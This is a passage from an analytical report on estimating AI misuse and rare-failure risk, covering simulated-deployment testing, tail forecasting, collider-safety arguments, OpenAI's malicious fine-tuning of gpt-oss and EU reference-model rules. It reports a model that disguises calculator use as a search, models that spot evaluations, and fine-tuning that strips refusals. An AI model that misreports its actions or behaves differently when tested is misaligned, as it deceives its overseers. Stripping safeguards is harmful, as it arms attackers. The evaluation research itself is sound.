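A developer can build part of this record before releasing a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write another. An automatic grader then looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, the new model rarely treats them as a test. When asked to identify evaluations, a model flagged at least 98.9 per cent of traditional test runs, but only about 5 per cent of real or simulated conversations.

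OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares its predictions with what happened after release, which few safety assessments allow. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which they expect to reduce. Over all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming the old model's rates would continue. It did better mainly where the rates changed a lot.

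The method works much less well for rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, such a behaviour could occur up to 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Simulating more conversations would help, but old conversations can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool that wasn't available at the time.

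### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The team calls the chance of the harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Testers can measure it to learn how close a query came to producing a harmful answer, even if it never did.

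To make the forecast, the analyst first turns the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. The analyst then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, these points should lie close to a straight line. Finally, the analyst extends the line to queries too rare to appear in the test. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score.

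| How rare the query is | Score | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

The worst query in a test of 1,000 would have had a 1.1 per cent chance, but the line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one with a 19 per cent chance.

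To check such forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They tested Anthropic models from 2024. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and the new method again had the smaller error on individual questions.

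This is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the forecasts are too low a third of the time, so a nuclear regulator would not accept them as upper bounds. The team also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not adapt to the model's refusals.

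In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a more basic weakness in the method. They applied it to real user messages marked as toxic, and scored each message by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models. They explain that this happens because a straight line through the highest test scores describes only the kinds of input in the test. In an experiment where users try to extract a password from a model, 0.32 per cent of the prompts were of an especially effective kind, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. No method of extending the line can work if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

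Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the forecast line, instead of changing the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. They trained only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative, since a model might leak the password later in its reply. They checked for such leaks and found none, but a developer would have to repeat the check for every new model.

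Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeating the same question also takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply. When the team drew 10,000 replies to each question from this model, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

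In one study, researchers used *importance sampling* to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10, and each such answer is 1,000 times as likely from it as from the original. The original gives a harmful answer about 1 time in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. But the estimate applies only to the questions the testers ask, and the researchers found that harmless-looking rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

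*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different behaviour, extreme consumption of computing resources. Across 12 models, the estimated chance of this behaviour varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. A developer therefore needs a new argument before applying a frequency measured for one model and one population of users to a different model or population.

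### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Physicists have found a much longer record without a disaster than any developer could collect. Particle colliders smash fragments of atoms together at close to the speed of light, and some people feared that this might destroy the Earth, for example by creating *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the physicists' reply, the *cosmic-ray argument*. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider can supply. The Moon and the stars are still there, so such collisions must be safe or extremely unlikely to cause a disaster.

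This resembles the rule of three with an enormous *n*. It needs no theory of how strange matter behaves, but the natural collisions must resemble the artificial ones. A cosmic ray strikes an almost stationary Moon, so any dangerous fragment would fly on at high speed and might pass straight through. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a slow fragment, which would have more time to react. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any dangerous fragments, and new stars would absorb them and explode. The team concluded from the number of exploding stars observed that the chance of a new collider at Brookhaven producing dangerous strange matter was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

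In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to treating such a limit as reassuring in itself. Over ten years of operation, the limit on the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁸. With the six billion people then alive, that allows an expected toll of 120 deaths, and few people would approve an ordinary experiment with that toll. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year to match existing policy on radiation, even with no value placed on future generations. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before physicists built the machine, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

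Kent's criticism applies whenever someone bounds a risk by calling an event's frequency negligible without stating how much harm the event would cause. He had not shown that the collider was dangerous. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that a disaster was impossible, and an upper limit of 120 expected deaths is compatible with a true figure of zero.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument itself. People can observe only a world that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if collisions often destroyed planets. They corrected for this by considering how long planets like the Earth take to form, and arrived at a limit of 10⁻¹² per year. The corrected risk was lower than the original estimate, but by then the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

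AI developers have no natural record comparable to that of cosmic rays, because language models do not occur in nature. The only long record available to them comes from their own products.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues draw a general conclusion from such cases. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

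P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

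A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strange-matter argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake. Experts make such mistakes even when the stakes are high and their theories are good. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because their model left out a reaction of one form of lithium.

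For premise 5, this means that a very low calculated frequency may add almost nothing to the total risk. If the chance of a flaw contributes one in a million, reducing the calculated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² hardly changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but nobody could be that sure of having done the calculation correctly.

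The weak point of the objection is its figure for the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would add only one in a billion to the risk, for a total of two in a billion. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. For colliders, a sceptic could say that the fear had little to support it, so a failed refutation would leave the risk small. A low figure would be much harder to defend for an AI model that has already completed attacks in tests.

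Some readers worry that the objection would apply even to dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out every way that might end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the objection to themselves. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is correct, the remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million still gives a total of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

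The practical remedy is to add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed Earth long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in one of these arguments need not invalidate the others. A developer could similarly support a claim that a scenario is rare with tests, limits on the system's tools and a record of its use, though the same oversight could undermine all three, as it can with safeguards.

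### Intervals instead of a single number

The figure of one in a million looks more exact than the guesses behind it. An analyst can instead give a *probability interval*, the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. Suppose reviewers agree only that the chance of a flaw lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and that the chance of catastrophe after a flaw lies between one in a million and 1 in 100. Multiplying these chances and adding the report's one in a billion gives a total between about one in a billion and 1 in 10,000.

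If the cut-off is one in a million, it falls inside this interval, so the analyst cannot justify leaving the scenario out but also cannot show that it is common enough to matter. A cautious rule would be to omit a scenario only if the top of its interval is below the cut-off. An analyst using a single best estimate, perhaps one in 3 million, would have left the scenario out without further discussion.

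Intervals also make it easier to add up the probabilities of the omitted scenarios. If each of 100 scenarios has at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds whether or not the scenarios are independent.

However, an honest probability interval may be too wide to be useful. Someone who knows nothing about a scenario can say only that its probability lies between 0 and 1, which never justifies leaving it out. Analysts under pressure may then narrow the interval by guessing, which reintroduces false precision. Jackson and colleagues observe that studies of catastrophic AI risk mostly give no explicit probabilities and instead convey uncertainty through narrative or several scenarios.

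### Harm with no natural worst case

A cut-off also assumes that the omitted scenarios are not so harmful that they matter despite being rare. Whether this is true depends on how quickly frequency falls as harm grows. Very tall people become rare so quickly that an architect can choose a height for doorways and forget the exceptions. Losses from some kinds of disaster have a *heavy tail*, which means that much larger events are only somewhat rarer. A common model is

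frequency of losses above *x* = (*x₀*/*x*)^α per year,

where *x₀* is the loss that is exceeded once a year on average. A smaller α gives a heavier tail.

If *x₀* is $1 million and α is 1, losses above $10 million occur once in 10 years, losses above $100 million once in 100 years, and losses above $1 billion once in 1,000 years. Each tenfold band of losses adds about $2.3 million a year to the average, because losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. An analyst who sets the cut-off at once in 1,000 years includes the three bands from $1 million to $1 billion but leaves out the three from $1 billion to $1 trillion, which make up half of the expected loss up to $1 trillion.

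If α is less than 1, each larger band adds more to the average than the one before, and the average has no limit unless something caps the losses. The worst event on record is also a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. With α equal to 1, the next loss to break the record has an even chance of being at least twice the old record, so a safety margin of 50 per cent above the record would often be too small.

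A tank or a reactor can release no more than it holds. Harm from AI must also have a limit, because the world has a limited number of people and a limited amount of property, but nobody could design a safeguard against the loss of everything. A useful bounding scenario therefore has to be less severe than that, and a heavy-tailed distribution has no obvious cutoff. It is also hard to tell how heavy the tail is, because analysts have to estimate α mostly from small incidents. Touzet and colleagues cite heavy tails and sparse data among their reasons for continually updating AI risk models with evaluations and incidents.

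### Planning for a scenario whatever its frequency

A defender of bounding scenarios can answer that many of these difficulties are avoidable, because analysts need a frequency to leave a scenario out but not to plan for it. A school can hold a fire drill without estimating how often schools burn down. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment ready for a loss of power and cooling, whatever natural disaster caused it. Operators could buy this equipment without first agreeing on how high a flood might rise.

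Setting frequency aside works best when one inexpensive measure helps in many scenarios. Otherwise, whoever pays for a measure has to consider how often the hazard occurs. Suppose a sea wall costs $100 million, lasts 50 years, and would prevent a flood that does $20 billion of damage. The wall costs $2 million a year, so on average it pays for itself only if the flood would come more than once in 10,000 years. If estimates range from once in 1,000 years to once in a million, the owner may still build it, but the same $100 million could be spent on a hazard that everyone agrees is common.

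There is also no obvious limit to what a planner might have to prepare for. In an extreme version of this problem, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a larger possible disaster justifies attention at a lower probability. It replies that the objection has little relevance to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. It adds that decision-makers in every field must use rough and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to examine a severe scenario, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it.

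When an AI developer guards against an attack that may never happen, much of the burden falls on users. A filter strict enough to stop the attack might also refuse 1 per cent of harmless requests. At 10 million requests a day, that is about 100,000 refusals, and some would affect doctors, or engineers trying to fix the kind of weakness the attack would exploit.

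## Bounding misuse by testing the most capable model an attacker could make

A developer can filter requests only while its model runs on computers it controls. Some developers publish their model's *weights*, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it in private and *fine-tune* it (train it further on new examples). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users can undo an open model's training to refuse dangerous requests, or fine-tune it to do harmful work better. The developer won't see them do it and can't take the model back.

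An attacker can modify the published version of a model, so tests of that version are a poor guide to misuse. The developer can instead make the most dangerous version it can and test it in private. A model's *capability ceiling* is the ability of the strongest version that any attacker could make. If that ceiling is below a dangerous level, every weaker version is below it too.

Suppose danger begins at a score of *D* on some test, and the developer's best attempt scores *T*. An attacker who copied the developer's methods would do as well, so the ceiling *C* is at least *T*. To put an upper limit on *C*, the developer also needs *g*, the most by which any attacker could beat that attempt:

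*C* ≤ *T* + *g*, so the model is below the dangerous level if *T* + *g* < *D*.

If *T* is 60 and *D* is 70, the argument holds as long as no attacker can gain another 10 points. The developer can measure *T*, but it has to choose *D* and argue for its value of *g*.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a language model in two sizes. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a procedure they call *malicious fine-tuning* (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

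OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical expertise, good training software, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training on gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch. To imitate the most sophisticated attackers, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods.

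They studied biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. They left out the third, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and they doubted that a little more training would get it there. In both areas they trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to do better in each area with tools such as a web browser.

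The danger level was OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The team's main point of comparison was o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. They ran four in-house biology tests.

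| Test | What it asks for | Adapted gpt-oss compared with o3 | Expert score | Adapted gpt-oss compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Obscure practical knowledge (multiple choice) | One point higher | 80% | Lower |
| ProtocolQA | The error in a published laboratory procedure | Lower | 54% | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in an unpublished procedure | Lower | 36.4% | Lower |
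| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | About 20% | Higher |

The last test shows why the team didn't rely on the published version. That version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the adapted one beat the experts.

In OpenAI's model card, the technical document released with gpt-oss, o3 still scores highest on Tacit Knowledge. The scores are not exactly comparable, because the researchers had tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card covers the final one. A one-point lead is too small to matter either way.

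SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the adapted model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 (a Chinese open-weight model) with a web browser. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. Across this wider set, according to OpenAI's card, the adapted model was below o3 "in overall reliability and depth".

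Fine-tuning achieved less in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, then tested it on harder puzzles for professionals. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of uncertainty, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. The team also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on each of five simulated networks, four of them easy. Without hints, no model succeeded on any of them.

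Wallace and colleagues say the gain was small because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, leaving no refusals to remove, and because web browsing helped only 4 per cent of the time. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, or gave up too soon on approaches that were working, problems that had little to do with hacking.

### From the test results to the release

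OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the work and concluded that even the adapted model did not reach High in either area. The reasoning can be set out in five premises:

1. No attacker within the assumed limits can make gpt-oss much more capable than OpenAI's adapted versions.
2. The tests measure the abilities that matter for serious harm.
3. On those tests, the adapted versions are no better overall than o3.
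4. o3 is below High, and a model below High is safe enough to release.
5. Attackers and dangers outside the study add little risk.

Conclusion: releasing gpt-oss will not put a dangerously capable model in an attacker's hands.

OpenAI's second argument was about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. If other open models are about as capable, an attacker gains little from gpt-oss. The researchers claimed only that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ends instead by claiming that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

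The first premise is that *g* is small, and the team gathered some evidence for it. They had copies of the model vote on answers, chose the best of several possible next steps, and trained it on another model's successful solutions. Voting did not improve the biology scores, and none of the extra methods added more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods in 2025.

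But the weights will still be available when methods have improved. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their supporting software was simple, and that restoring the hazardous documents they had filtered out of the original training data might make the model more capable. The cybersecurity failures are a particular concern because they were so ordinary that someone with no knowledge of hacking might later raise the scores by writing software that keeps an agent on schedule and handles its tools properly.

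Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour than ordinary tests do. This is true only if the testers are about as good as any later attacker. In its card, OpenAI describes its cybersecurity results as probable "lower bounds on model capability", which is the safer reading.

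By the time methods improve, attackers may well have better models to start from and no reason to use gpt-oss. That would limit the marginal risk of the release, but it wouldn't show that the ceiling holds. It also depends on the better models being as easy to obtain and strip of their safeguards as gpt-oss.

Allowing more tries also raises the upper bound on what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one inside a company's live network probably couldn't, because somebody would notice the failures.

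The difficulty with premise 2 is that most of the tests are harmless substitutes. A model that can find the mistake in a written procedure may be of little use to a novice who can't carry the procedure out, and a model that fails the test might still help in some way that nobody measured. The results on the simulated networks are good evidence that the models of the time couldn't run an attack alone, but they don't show how close any model came, because every model scored zero.

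Premise 3 is the best supported, but it concerns capability, and two equally capable models can carry different risks. The public had no access to the version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The team used it to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI can watch for such attempts and close the account, but it can't do that with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss.

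### Attackers with more money

An attacker with much greater resources wouldn't need gpt-oss. They could train a harmful model of their own, which is the usual reason for ignoring richer attackers and the one given in *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a paper on a different defence for open models.

This argument has a gap, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose OpenAI's adaptation cost $5 million and building an equally good model from scratch would cost $50 million. An attacker with $20 million can't build one, but can spend four times as much on gpt-oss as the test assumed. Even an attacker with $50 million would save most of it by starting from the published weights.

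Someone other than the attacker may also improve the model. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the result. OpenAI's assumptions exclude this case, as METR (2025) notes. Tse and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a professional team removes the safeguards and ordinary users download the unsafe copy. An attacker with only a laptop can then use a model that someone else spent millions of dollars improving. To cover such cases, a tester would have to base the budget on the richest group likely to publish an improved version, whatever its intentions.

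### The comparison with other open models

To estimate marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. The adapted gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, with a statistically significant lead on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, at least one of the other three models scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without its browser, or better.

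The team did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools, and says it therefore underestimated their worst-case abilities. This error is on the cautious side for the marginal argument, because with the same training the rivals would probably have caught up somewhat and gpt-oss would have seemed to add less. Nobody knows how much less, since models can differ in how much they gain from fine-tuning.

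The omission matters more for estimating absolute risk. An adapted rival might have reached High, in which case gpt-oss would add little to an already dangerous situation. Low marginal risk therefore does not limit the total risk, though it is a reason not to blame the new release for it.

### METR's review and the unpublished threshold

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR saw an early draft, details of the training data, and results from the same procedure on an older model, o4-mini. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

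METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, so the totals match if one that METR calls partly addressed is included. METR marked six as urgent and considers five of those done. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, added training data more like the test, and separated failures due to refusal from those due to inability.

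The sixth urgent item was a request for clear criteria, with reasons, for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that covers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (set before the tests) for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. OpenAI's model card nevertheless lists this recommendation as implemented.

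An outsider can't check premise 4 without knowing the threshold. METR reports that o3 beat the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and missed it only on ProtocolQA. If a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as High, only ProtocolQA was keeping o3 below the threshold, and adding TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also falls short, made the threshold harder to reach. If High depends on an overall judgment, o3 may have been close to the threshold or well below it. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. o3 may therefore have been close to the danger level, and the adapted gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's four tests.

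OpenAI acted on 11 of its reviewers' 22 recommendations, and its card explains why it declined three urgent ones. One reviewer wanted ProtocolQA dropped because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed. Another recommendation was to let the model pick the best of several attempts on every test, but OpenAI expected little gain. It also declined to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse, because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions. That is a fair point about the tests, but it leaves open how useful combining open and closed models would be to someone with a harmful goal.

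METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says OpenAI had it remove one reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, and that its conclusions did not change. The review is good evidence that outside experts improved the test, but weaker evidence for the conclusion OpenAI drew from it, which METR was not asked to judge.

### Reference models and the European code

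In the gpt-oss study, o3 served as a *reference model*, a model, already judged acceptable, that a developer compares a new one to. If the reference model is below the danger level and the new model is no more dangerous, the new model is also below that level. The developer doesn't have to know exactly where the danger level lies.

The European Union has written this argument into its Code of Practice, a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to meet their legal duties for the most advanced models. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to one particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the conditions. A model can serve as a safe reference if:

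- the developer put it on the market before the chapter was published, or completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable, and sent its report to the EU's AI Office;
- the company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards (it may assume this for its own models, but for anyone else's it needs everything required for a full assessment, including the weights);
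- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model qualifies if it also meets three conditions:

- After searching for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different scenario for that risk than with the reference.
- On up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks" of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk, its scores are all equal to or lower than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
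- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think that it is materially higher.

The developer has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty, such as measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

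A developer whose model qualifies need not have independent outsiders evaluate it before release or give them free access afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also need not publish summaries of its safety documents. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that releases a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

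That sensibly saves work, and the conditions are stricter than a comparison of overall scores. They apply the covering test to benchmarks by requiring every score to be no higher, so a model that is weaker overall but better at biology should not pass. The other conditions deal with dangers that the benchmarks miss. If OpenAI had tried to qualify gpt-oss by comparison with o3, the scores might have been low enough, but the safeguards were very different, since OpenAI can monitor o3's users but not people who download gpt-oss. Publishing the weights also makes new scenarios possible, such as the start-up that retrains the model and shares it.

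The weakest condition is the one on benchmarks. Elsewhere the code requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, by fine-tuning if appropriate. A light-weight benchmark may not do this, so two models could get the same score even if an attacker could draw more ability out of one than the other. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 200 questions, a model that gets half of them right on average can score 7 percentage points higher or lower, so a real improvement of several points could look like noise. A careful developer would use the safety margin to allow for this, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

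The code uses a simpler comparison for theft. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. A thief could download the better model instead. But the provision doesn't define "inferior" for cases where each model is better at something. Each stronger open-weight release also exempts more models from this duty.

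### Small steps that add up

Comparison with a reference model has a known weakness. Suppose danger begins at a score of 70, the first reference model scores 50, and a developer may ignore increases of up to 2 points. The next model scores 52 and becomes the reference for one that scores 54. The tenth new model scores 70, although no model was more than 2 points above the one before. If *s₀* is the first score and *δ* the permitted increase, then after *n* releases

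*sₙ* ≤ *s₀* + *nδ*,

which has no upper limit as *n* grows. This is the *ratchet objection*. Wallace and colleagues raise it themselves, warning that a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any clear jump.

The gpt-oss study shows how the process might work between companies. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the adapted version scored several points higher on SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the study was under way, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. The next developer could compare its model with gpt-oss and all three rivals in the same way, and each company's claim about its own release could be true while the total risk kept rising.

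One remedy is to compare every new model with the first reference instead of the latest. The scores then satisfy *sₙ* ≤ *s₀* + *δ* however many releases there are. But as models improve, hardly any new model will pass, so a developer would have to justify most releases by a full assessment. This seems right for a model at the frontier, since the comparison was meant to save work on models that are not new in any important way.

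The European code may already block some chains of reference models. A model released after the code can become a reference only once its developer has "completed the full systemic risk assessment". A developer that skipped outside evaluation because its model was similarly safe has arguably not completed that assessment, since the code elsewhere refers to the "exempted" parts of it. But the developer could argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions still counts as complete. If the AI Office accepted that reading, a similarly safe model could become the reference for the next one.

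Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. If the danger level is fixed, the chain in the example has to stop before 70, however small the last step is. Tse and colleagues advise developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. Both remedies require knowing roughly where the danger level is, which using a reference model was supposed to make unnecessary.

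A rising score may also not always mean a rising risk. If hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers strengthen their defences, an ability that was dangerous in 2025 may be less so in 2027. In Tse and colleagues' method, whether a model is above the threshold can therefore depend on how well society could withstand the harm. They also point out that open models help defenders. But defenders need that help before attackers act, and a developer that relies on it needs evidence about those defences as well as about its model.

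### Open-weight releases and studies since gpt-oss

By 2026 the comparison with o3 was badly out of date. In August 2025 no model could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. In the AISI tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network with strong defences on every completed run. The AISI tests differ from OpenAI's, and GPT-6 Astra's weights are not public, but a model could now be far behind the frontier and still be much more capable than o3.

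This creates a problem for one part of the framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They recommend the most intensive testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. As closed models improve, more capable open models qualify for the lighter measures. The framework also requires developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses a fixed "red line", which limits how capable those models can get if the red lines are in the right place.

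In other respects the framework is stricter than the comparison OpenAI made. Tse and colleagues say a model must be fine-tuned by a simulated attacker before an open release. They also say the danger threshold should be set at a lower level of capability for an open model than for a closed one, because more people can alter an open model and nobody can supervise them. By that standard, matching o3 would not be enough, since OpenAI had judged o3 as a model whose use it could control. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the threshold should be.

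Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested it first under controlled conditions, then more users got access through Z.AI's own service, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage gave the company a chance to stop, which OpenAI would not have had after putting gpt-oss online. But staging does not change how capable a model attackers could make once the weights are public, so the bound still depends on whether anyone tested a version that capable. The framework that presents the release as an example, which Z.AI helped to write, gives the order of the steps but no scores.

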